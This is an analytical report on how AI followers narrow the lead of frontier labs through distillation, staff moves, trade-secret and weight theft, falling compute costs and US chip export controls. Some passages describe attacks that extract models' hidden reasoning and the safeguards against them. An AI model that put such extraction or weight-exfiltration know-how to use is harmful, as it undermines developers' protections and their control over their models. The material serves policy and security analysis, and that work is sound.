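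OpenAI then made its models' reasoning much harder to extract. In its own tests, attacks that succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer system checks whether a model is leaking its reasoning into the commands it sends to other software. It also discards earlier reasoning if a user edits the conversation that led to it. O'Shei objects that paying customers also need to see the reasoning, because it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong.

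By late November, the safeguards seemed to be having some effect. Z.ai missed its November date for releasing GLM-5.5, its next large model, partly because of better protection against distillation, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). A person familiar with Moonshot said much the same about its work. But Moonshot had by then begun using models from Google and Meta instead, and The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many other Chinese developers were also turning to Google. When only one or two companies block distillation, they mainly protect the abilities that no other available model has.

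### What a teacher cannot supply

Lambert thinks distillation is useful but that the accusations exaggerate it. He told Shao in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs* that Anthropic's evidence was not large enough to show theft on a mass scale. He also wants governments to distinguish customers who pay for ordinary answers from those who trick a model into revealing its hidden reasoning. Small companies and academics depend on buying ordinary answers and would suffer from a general ban. Lambert did not know how much Chinese developers relied on each practice.

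Large-scale reinforcement learning is the main thing a teacher's answers cannot replace. A developer has to build environments where its model can practise, such as working copies of software with tests that check whether a repair succeeded, and it needs compute for an enormous number of attempts. A teacher can write some of the tasks and grade some of the attempts, but the student still has to make the attempts itself.

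Lambert also expects American companies to pull ahead in law, health care and finance. Training for these fields uses data from professionals who charge hundreds of dollars an hour, and Lambert doubts that Chinese developers will pay for it. A researcher in Beijing told Shao that developers there wait two or three months until an American company's exclusive right to a dataset expires, then buy the data for a tenth or a twentieth of the price. If this is common, some of the lag that people attribute to distillation may come from waiting for exclusive rights to expire.

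### Released and withheld models

Distillation needs access to the teacher. It should speed up catch-up to models that customers can use and fail against a model that its developer keeps to itself. Suppose a follower would need 10 months to reach a capability through its own research. If it can use a teacher, it needs three months, one to collect answers and two to train. It arrives by whichever route is faster:

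arrival in months = the smaller of 10 and (months withheld + 3)

The follower catches up after three months if the leader releases the model immediately, and after seven if the leader withholds it for four months. Withholding it for longer than seven months does not extend the lead further, because the follower's own research succeeds first.

Withholding can gain at most seven months here, the time distillation would have saved. If the follower's own research would take only five months, withholding can gain at most two. Withholding models should therefore gain a lot of time if distillation explains most of China's progress, and less if it explains little, at least against followers able to train their own models.

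In practice, withholding a model does not fully prevent a follower from training on the leader's outputs. The follower can still learn from older models, which strengthens its own research. Partners with access to the withheld model may leak its answers, and the leader may release a smaller model distilled from it. If a released model refuses to write exploits, the follower can still use it to learn general programming, which is a large part of the skill.

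### Measuring distillation's share of the lag

Nobody appears to have published a good estimate of how many months distillation cuts from the lag. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calls it "part of the reason" in a comment quoted by Just Security, but none of these statements includes a measurement.

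The most direct test would be to train two copies of a large model with the same compute, give only one of them a teacher model's answers, and record how much longer the other took to reach the same level. DeepSeek's experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model comes close, but the model was small and the experiment compared scores instead of time. Chinese developers could also disclose how much of their training data came from American models and how much each model improved after using it. Outside analysts can search a student model's writing for words and phrases that a teacher model uses often. Such analysis suggests that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to Google's at some point, but it cannot show what either contributed.

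Distillation could also explain why the open-weight lag differs between skills. Anthropic found that all three campaigns concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning as an agent, and Dborin found that the lag in coding had shrunk to a month or two. But coding is well suited to reinforcement learning, because programs are easy to check automatically, and developers may simply have worked harder on it.

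The crackdown of autumn 2026 could serve as a natural experiment if followers' lags grew afterwards. The nearest thing to a result so far is the delay to GLM-5.5, which is hard to interpret because the safeguards accounted for only part of it. The model was also about four times the size of the one behind GLM-5.4, and new American limits on overseas computing, which took effect in the same month, could postpone the release to early 2027 or later. A cleaner test would compare how far followers lag behind released models with how far they lag behind models of similar strength that outsiders could not use.

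## People who change employers, and stolen secrets

Withholding a model keeps rivals from training on its answers, but the employees who built it can still join a rival and bring what they have learned. An employee can also steal documents or even the model's weights. Stolen weights can end a lead at once, while hiring someone usually saves a follower only some of its research.

### What a person can carry that a paper cannot

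Tacit knowledge is know-how that people and teams have but that written instructions do not capture. Training a large model takes a good deal of it. A run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and the model's errors sometimes jump for no obvious reason. The engineers then have to decide whether to wait or go back to a saved copy and change a setting. Someone who has dealt with many such jumps can often tell which ones matter without being able to state a rule.

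Researchers have other useful knowledge that they could write down but seldom publish. A paper usually describes the version that worked and leaves out most of those that failed. A recruit who remembers the failures can save a follower from repeating them, as a detailed published method would. Recruits also bring a sense of what to try next, which stays useful after the experiments they remember are out of date.

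*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, is based on consultations with 20 experts about how AI methods leak. An idea is harder to protect if it is short, if many employees need it, or if outsiders can infer it from the product. Some of the most valuable ideas are very short. The experts thought a rival could have picked up the attention mechanism, the core of modern language models, from a conversation at a party. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to take, though someone who knows its design could help rebuild it.

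### Moves towards and away from the leaders

The best-known moves are by people who left to start companies. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021, and researchers from DeepMind and Meta started Mistral in 2023. A founding team brings more than a single recruit can, because its members already know how to work together. But a new company's progress also depends on raising money and buying compute, so it does not show how much the founders' knowledge contributed.

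Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that researchers move in both directions. Some leave OpenAI for Mistral, which has much less compute, but many others leave universities for rich companies. Ho gives no count of these moves, so this evidence is anecdotal. A junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for living costs, Ho puts the American salaries at about twice DeepSeek's.

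High pay and plentiful compute draw talented people to the leaders. The leading companies also cluster around San Francisco, where they can learn from one another more easily than a distant follower can. Meta's hiring spree for its Superintelligence Labs will help show how far a company can advance by recruiting from rivals, but in April 2026 Ho considered it too early to judge.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

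The most detailed figures on a follower's staff come from two studies of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's main papers. Johnston and Zegart, in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, covered five papers in 2025. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution added two more.

| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known careers | 201 | 271 |
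| Careers entirely in China | 55.2% | 53.5% |
| Any position in the United States | 49 people (24%) | 80 people (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

More than half of these researchers had never worked outside China, so they could not have brought home know-how from an American employer. In the first study, 63% of those with American experience had spent only one year in the United States. An American position could also be a university post, where a researcher would learn a great deal about AI but not how OpenAI trains its models.

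Experience abroad may matter more among DeepSeek's leading researchers. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, 10 had spent their whole careers in China, a smaller share than among the other authors. The 80 people with American experience were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each.

The update reports that 70.3% of the DeepSeek authors who had worked in more than one country ended up in China, but Ho believes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Both can be right, because Johnston and Zegart started from people who had written DeepSeek papers, and a researcher who trained in the United States and stayed would rarely be among them. Their figures show where DeepSeek found its staff but cannot show what share of all Chinese researchers return. The same problem affects their finding that people who spent longer in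 the United States were no more likely to remain there. That finding also rests on only 13 people who had spent five years or more in the country.

The studies show that a strong follower can train most of its own staff, so stopping people from leaving American laboratories would not have stopped DeepSeek. According to a Hoover Institution summary, Johnston and Zegart also warn that visa limits on Chinese students could backfire by speeding up the training of researchers within China.

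### How much one departure shortens the lag

None of these studies measures how many months a single recruit saves. A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a follower needs W months to work out a method by itself. A recruit arrives after h months and removes a share s of the remaining work:

months saved = s × (W − h)

If the work would take the follower six months and a recruit halves whatever remains, the recruit saves three months by arriving on the first day, or a month and a half by arriving after three months. A second recruit from the same team adds less, because the two know many of the same things. If each knows a random half of the answers, together they know three quarters, so a second recruit who also arrives on the first day saves only another month and a half. Neither recruit shortens the training run that follows or supplies chips.

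A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a rival for a set period after leaving. In this example, a three-month clause would halve the benefit of the first recruit and a six-month clause would remove it. Such clauses could therefore matter when followers are four to eight months behind. But California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, refuses to enforce almost all of them. An American employer would also struggle to enforce one against somebody who had moved to China. And if Ho is right that talent flows mainly towards the richest companies, a general ban on changing employers could keep more recruits from the leaders than from the followers.

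Trade secret law lets people change jobs but forbids them to take or reveal confidential information. It works better for files than for what people remember. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that former employees may not realise something they know is a secret. Current employees also reveal secrets, for example when a stranger at a conference steers a friendly technical conversation towards confidential information.

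### Stolen methods and stolen weights

A thief who has a model's weights can run the model without doing any research. RAND (2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $78 million, and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. That $78 million would therefore buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

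A follower who steals a model's weights can catch up in the time it takes to copy the files and set up the chips. If the thief publishes the weights, everyone with suitable hardware can catch up too. A thief who can't train models will fall behind again as the frontier advances, but one theft is enough to get a specific capability the model already has, such as writing exploits.

A stolen method doesn't immediately make a developer's models more capable, but the developer can use it in every model it trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival that had stolen this technique before publication could have improved each of its later language models. It would still have needed compute, data and engineers, so a stolen method is most useful to a follower that is already strong.

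Weights are easier to guard than methods because they are so large. If a company's equipment limited outgoing data to 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need almost four months to copy one terabyte, and the largest models take up several. A two-page description of a method would get through in a fraction of a second, or an engineer could simply remember it. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would fail and interfere with legitimate work.

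By 2024, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. The two were Meta's Llama and a model whose leak Mistral's chief executive confirmed in January 2024.

### The case of Linwei Ding

The criminal case against Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, concerned methods and designs. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, the networking equipment that connects them and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. During this period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began to found another, Zhisuan. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI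 Secrets in China Espionage Trial* reports that Ding told investors he was one of only ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires a link to a foreign government. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions and let the theft convictions stand (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). Chhabria wrote that the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)).

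On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three entities connected with it. Americans may no longer buy significant stakes in any of the five (China Money Network (2026), *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*).

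The case proves that one employee could take a lot of valuable material, but not that a follower caught up any sooner as a result. The convictions depend on what Ding took and intended, and Courthouse News reported that he argued he had never disclosed the secrets to anyone. Anyone who obtained the documents would also have had to manufacture the chips and assemble them by the thousand. Prosecutors first charged Ding 22 months after the uploads began, about three times a follower's typical lag. The threat of prosecution may discourage theft, but a follower could have made full use of a stolen method by the time a case reached court.

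The clearest cases of people carrying a technology to a follower are older. They include the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, German rocket engineers, and staff who moved between chipmakers.

### Compartments and clearances

RAND's 2024 study of how to secure model weights drew on interviews with 32 experts and defined five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one before. The 2026 study applied the same levels to methods.

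| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures added to protect methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Monitoring of important devices and networks |
| 2 | A professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, separate secrecy agreements, monitoring of staff behaviour |
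| 4 | 100 state specialists with a year and $10 million | Encrypted barriers between compartments, limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | 1,000 state specialists with years and $1 billion | Security clearances, no staff shared between top compartments, housing on site |

In 2024, RAND judged that no company could yet reach level 5 security for model weights, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Some companies apparently had trouble even with level 2, which requires developers to keep weights only on servers. *Security*, a later talk on protecting data centres, mentions that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops.

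The 2026 study found more ways to steal methods than to steal weights. It lists 44, including six that the earlier study had not covered, such as learning secrets from former employees. The experts thought even an amateur could exploit former employees, because this depends more on the company's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

Compartments reduce the number of people who know any one secret. Suppose 100 employees know a method and each has a 2% chance per year of taking it to a particular rival. The expected wait until one of them does is six months, compared with five years if only ten people know it. But if the rival would work out the method by itself in six months, compartments only raise the expected time until it has the method from 3.8 months to 5.7. The added delay would be longer for a method that outsiders could not easily rediscover.

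A security clearance involves a background investigation before a person gets access to secrets. It may keep out a spy, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it an imperfect defence even against spies. It does not stop an honest employee from changing jobs later, and it can exclude foreign researchers.

The experts agreed that strict compartments would slow research, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the slowdown. A slower leader can lose part of the lead it is trying to protect. Suppose the leader would reach a capability in month 12 and the follower in month 18. If compartments make the leader's research 10% slower, it reaches the capability in month 13.3. The lead then grows only if compartments delay the follower by more than 1.3 months. A delay of 1.9 months, as in the example above,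 would add only about 0.6 months to the lead.

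## The falling cost of reaching a fixed capability

A follower can wait for a capability to become cheap, even if it doesn't hire a rival's staff or steal its files. How long it must wait depends on what it has to pay for, because different costs fall at different speeds. A company that wants its own model pays for training, a customer of somebody else's model pays for each answer, and a person who downloads an open-weight model needs a computer that can run it. The best-known figure, a 13-fold fall every year, describes only the cost of answers.

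### What lowers each cost

Better chips slowly lower all three costs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year, or doubles roughly every two and a half years. Most of the other savings come from algorithms and data.

Training becomes cheaper when a network learns more from each calculation, or when developers filter out repetitive and uninformative text that would waste computation. Running a model becomes cheaper mainly when a smaller model can do the same work, because the computation for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters the model uses.

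Developers can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run, by training a small model for much longer than usual until it performs like a larger one. Tadepalli cites another estimate that using 10 to 100 times more compute in training cuts the compute needed to run the model about ten-fold. A company with many customers may find this worth paying for, since it trains a model once and runs it billions of times. The price of an answer can therefore fall even if training such a model has become no cheaper for a follower.

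### The cost of an answer

Roodman and Bye got the 13-fold figure by tracking, over three years, the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47% per quarter on average, which compounds to 13-fold a year. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year on the games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics.

The main example is a score of 75% on the GPQA-Diamond science questions. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could reach that score at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question.

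Roodman and Bye calculate the drop as 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen only 47-fold, to about 0.6 cents per question. The example is steeper than average, probably because it begins soon after models first reached that score. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may be able to charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors arrive. Cheaper chips explain very little of the drop, since an improvement of 1.3-fold a year would have cut the cost by only a third.

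The cost of an answer affects how many attempts an attacker can make. If finding a software flaw took 100,000 queries, the bill would be $30,000 at the first price and $40 at the second. But Luna runs on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI can refuse the request. Costs may have fallen more slowly for an attacker who has to use open-weight models. *The Price of Progress* (2025), as Tadepalli summarises it, examined these models separately and found that better software cut the cost of a given GPQA-Diamond score about 3.2-fold a year. Cheaper chips bring the total reduction to roughly 4-fold a year.

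In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok sees the falling cost as a reason to worry less about open models, because the leading companies' own models also become cheaper at any given level of performance. This gives ordinary customers less reason to switch to an open-weight model, but a customer whom the leading companies have turned away has as much reason to use one as before.

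*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) finds a much slower decline. Zhu's index uses prices for 3,208 models to track the market price of a given level of ability over 2025 and 2026. The price per token fell about 2.1-fold a year, but the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens for each task. Much of the disagreement probably arises because Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest model that reaches a score, while Zhu follows prices across the market, where many customers pay for more expensive models. An attacker who needs one particular skill can look for the cheapest model that has it, so the faster figure is more relevant to misuse.

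Zhu also shows that such rates are sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Removing the benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data left the ranking of models almost unchanged but altered the yearly rate of decline by a factor of 1.6. A set of benchmarks can therefore rank models adequately and still give the wrong rate of decline.

### Running a model on a home computer

The best open-weight models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Around the same time, Epoch AI estimated a lag of 3.5 months for open-weight models of any size, so home users had to wait up to eight or nine months longer than organisations with large computers. The consumer-card finding doesn't cover models released since, and it relies on general benchmarks and users' votes, which are a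 poor guide to skills such as carrying out a long attack on a network.

Memory usually limits which models a home computer can run. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, which usually reduces accuracy slightly, the 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming card. R1 itself takes up more than 330 gigabytes at the same compression. R1 is cheap to run in a data centre because it uses only some of its parameters for each token, a design called a mixture of experts, but the computer still has to hold all of them in memory. A design that saves money for companies with large servers may therefore not help someone at home, who has to wait for a model with fewer total parameters.

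### The compute needed for training

Estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient range from less than 2-fold to 60-fold a year. One way to measure this is to choose a level of capability and track how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls across successive models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, shows that this method can go badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, a five-fold saving every month would come to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

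Another way is to fit an equation to many models at once. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 with 231 language models and got the 3-fold figure that many forecasts use. They had to assume that every developer's methods were equally good at any given time. Ho now considers this assumption clearly false and accepts that the error could be large in either direction. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later study by Ho and others, used both approaches.

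Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can change one thing at a time. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. Compared with the oldest versions, the newest text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest recipe cut it 3.7-fold. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, researchers were training programs to predict which pages would improve a model.

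| Source | Method | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Experiments with small models | 1.6-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Equation fitted to 231 models | 3-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Equation fitted to benchmark scores | 6-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Direct comparison of models | 10-fold (median) |
| *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | Direct comparison of models | 16-fold (median), 60-fold (weighted mean) |

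The experiments leave out distillation and the later stages of training, which help followers a great deal. The direct comparisons can include both, but they usually count only the compute used to train the student model and ignore its teacher's. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Ignoring the teacher's compute exaggerates the field's overall progress, but it gives the right figure for a follower that did not have to train the teacher.

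Ho's best guess is a 10-fold fall each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The *Catch up* post estimates 20-fold for followers, with a range of 2 to 200. If chips also improve 1.3-fold a year, Ho's best guess implies that training costs fall 13-fold a year, which matches Roodman and Bye's figure for answers only by coincidence. Under the falling-cost formula, Ho's range means that a follower with a fixed budget of a tenth of the original cost would wait from under 7 months to almost two and a half years.

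Researchers have put the yearly software gain at about 3-fold both for training and for running open-weight models. This is another coincidence that has probably made the evidence look stronger than it is, because the two figures do not confirm each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that they measure different things, and that the gain in running models comes mostly from distillation.

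### Innovations that pay off only at large scale

Some innovations save far more compute in a large training run than in a small one. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call these compute-dependent. A compute-independent innovation saves about the same proportion at any scale. They measure the saving as

compute-equivalent gain = compute with the old method / compute with the new method

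where both methods reach the same performance.

Their main example of compute dependence is the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. A transformer compares all the words in a passage at once, while earlier designs worked through them one by one. In the translation tests that introduced it in 2017, the best earlier system for English to German, a group of models working together, took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ calculations to train. A single transformer did better with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, about 23 times fewer. For English to French, a larger transformer matched a similar group with a fiftieth of the compute. In very small networks, comparing all the words takes more compute than the improvement justifies, and earlier designs can be more efficient.

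Sanderson and colleagues also tested small models. Three compute-independent innovations together gave a gain of 3.5. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller models worse and had little net effect on the larger ones. These results fit the theory, but even the larger models were far too small to show the big gains it predicts.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the efficiency gain changes with scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. Extending this trend to 2023 compute budgets gives a 352-fold gain for the first version of the transformer.

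By this estimate, all the studied innovations from 2012 to 2023 add up to a 3,360-fold gain for a large training run, or 2.1-fold a year. For a very small run, the gain could be as little as 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. The larger figure depends on a long extrapolation, because the LSTM experiments used about 100,000 times less compute than the large runs. The growth of the advantage within the experiments is more certain.

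Compute dependence favours the leader because the same idea improves its models more, and the leader is also more likely to find the idea. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer uses. When researchers introduced it in 2019, they tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, so it looked unimportant. It became valuable only as models grew.

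Tom Davidson, who studies the pace of AI progress, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few companies can afford the largest runs. Josephson, who worked with Sanderson, replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of top chips, which is enough to spot a promising idea but more than most independent researchers can get.

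A follower can still benefit from an idea it could never have discovered. Suppose a capability needs 100 units of compute, and a new method that works well at large scale cuts this to 5. Once the method is public, any follower with 5 units can reach the capability. If the next innovation helps only above 50 units, the leader gets a better model, but the old capability still needs 5 units. The compute needed for a fixed capability should therefore fall more slowly once it is low, unless people keep finding savings that work at small scale.

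Better data seems to be one such saving, since Patel and Han found the 12-fold gain in small models. They suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which can also learn from mediocre text. If so, better data helps small developers more than it helps the leader. The gains may slow, because most of the collections they tested were selected from the same pool of web pages.

Large followers can also use compute-dependent innovations. DeepSeek-V3, which relied on several, took 2.8 million chip-hours to train. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million hours on better chips and performed about as well or worse. The groups that can't use these innovations are much smaller than DeepSeek.

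### Whether cheap models approach the best

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson argue that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the best. In their model, as described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, two developers each start by spending $1,000 on training. The leader's spending grows 3.6-fold a year, while the other's stays the same. Both train on the same kind of data and benefit equally from better chips and algorithms.

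The argument measures performance by loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Lower is better. In a simplified form, loss depends on compute as follows:

loss = minimum + k / Cᵞ

Here C is compute adjusted for better algorithms, and k and γ are constants. One well-known study estimates γ at 0.154, which means that ten times more compute removes 30% of the remaining loss above the minimum. Each further tenfold increase removes 30% of a smaller amount, so the leader's extra spending reduces loss by less and less.

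The table applies this formula to the two developers. It assumes that better algorithms double the effectiveness of a given budget every eight months and that better chips double it every two years, so together they make the budget four times as effective each year. Both developers start with a loss of 100 above the minimum.

| Years after the start | Leader's remaining loss | Low-budget developer's remaining loss | Gap | Years until the low-budget developer reaches the leader's present level |
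|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 | 53 | 24 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 9 | 28 | 19 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.2 |

The gap in loss peaks after about three years and then shrinks, as the argument predicts, but the lag keeps growing. In the tenth year, the low-budget developer needs more than three times as long to reach the leader's current level as it did in the third, even though the two models are closer in performance. This kind of convergence would therefore not shorten the lead for a dangerous capability that appears only at low loss, though it would matter if the remaining difference in loss had no practical effect. The lags would be shorter if the low-budget developer's spending grew, as real followers' spending does.

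Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson acknowledge that a new method could restore the advantage of large budgets, and that training on material that AI systems generate themselves may not follow the same curve. They also acknowledge that a small difference in performance can decide a contest between opponents. They cite signs of rapid convergence among commercial models that run on a fixed budget, but the data are sparse.

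In a remark that Josephson quotes, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says that companies instead devote the savings entirely to "training smarter models, limited only by the company's financial resources". Anthropic's own spending fits this description. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to a yearly rate of almost $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about 5-fold a year.

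Higher spending alone does not refute the argument, because the calculation already assumes that the leader's budget grows 3.6-fold a year. It is a good reply only if the money buys abilities that loss measures badly, such as working on a long task without losing track. The lags measured so far favour Amodei's side, since they show no reliable convergence in general capability. But even if leaders keep moving ahead, their older capabilities still become cheap to reach. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson suggest that regulators concentrate on the large companies while those companies are still well ahead, to work out safety procedures for powerful models before almost anyone can train one.

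## Export controls on AI chips

The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, but a follower that trains its own model still needs some. Governments use export controls on chips to limit how much it can get. The main example is the American controls on China. Chip controls slow a follower's work on every ability, especially work that needs the most compute, whereas withholding a model keeps only that model's abilities from rivals.

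### The rules from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, first required licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. The chip designer Nvidia then sold China the H800, a version with connections between chips slow enough to fall outside the limits, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

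New rules in November 2023 covered such chips too. They extended the controls on chipmaking equipment to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes, according to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. They also required a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to another country, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

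American policy then loosened for a time. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up licensing for chip sales worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began judging applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie.

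The unenforced rule also caused confusion about overseas subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) describes concern that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to obtain Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences. On 31 May, BIS (2026) said in guidance that the 2023 licence requirement for such sales still applied.

None of these rules stopped Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries. BIS had concluded in 2009 and 2014 that its export rules did not cover computing power supplied over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies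 a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China. Data centres that already supply such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Sellers also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient is an American company.

The threshold for a significant amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across one data centre or several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 carries out about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000, and the threshold equals about 750 such chips. A follower that stayed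 just below the threshold could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run of 2.8 million chip-hours in just over five months, but it could not train a 2026 frontier model.

### Training, experiments and service

A developer needs chips to run experiments that help it decide what to train, to do the final training runs, and to serve customers. Suppose a follower has 10,000 chips and uses 2,000 for a training run, 5,000 for experiments and 3,000 for customers. If it loses 4,000 rented chips, it can still finish the run on time by cutting experiments from 5,000 chips to 1,000, but it will then know much less about how to build its next model. A chip control may therefore have little visible effect on the first release after it begins and a large effect on the second.

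The follower could instead serve fewer customers, but it would then earn less and have less money for the next model. A developer that publishes its model's weights can let other companies run the model, but those companies then collect much of the revenue.

Large training runs are the easiest of the three uses to restrict. The chips in a run have to exchange data constantly, so they normally sit in one data centre or a few closely linked ones. Experiments are easier to divide between sites. A follower could run separate experiments on 700 rented chips in each of four unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold in all of them.

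### How followers get chips anyway

When an export control blocks new sales, a follower keeps the chips it already owns, which work for years. A follower that expects a control can also stockpile chips before it takes effect. Stockpiles matter less over time, because newer chips do more work for the same money and electricity, and because developing frontier AI takes more and more chips.

Smugglers can supply newer chips, but it is hard to know how many. The best-known recent case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. The authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The Commerce Department began to investigate in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. In November 2026,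 the American criminal investigation was still open, and Singapore and Malaysia were also investigating. If the suspicion is correct, a follower could have trained several models with the chips before any case reached court.

Renting computing power was simpler because it was legal. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot rents the computing power it uses for training and prefers overseas providers. The company dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre as the new rule approached, and has since looked for capacity in Europe. The rule also applies to European data centres, so Moonshot would have to stay below the threshold there or find a provider that can get a licence.

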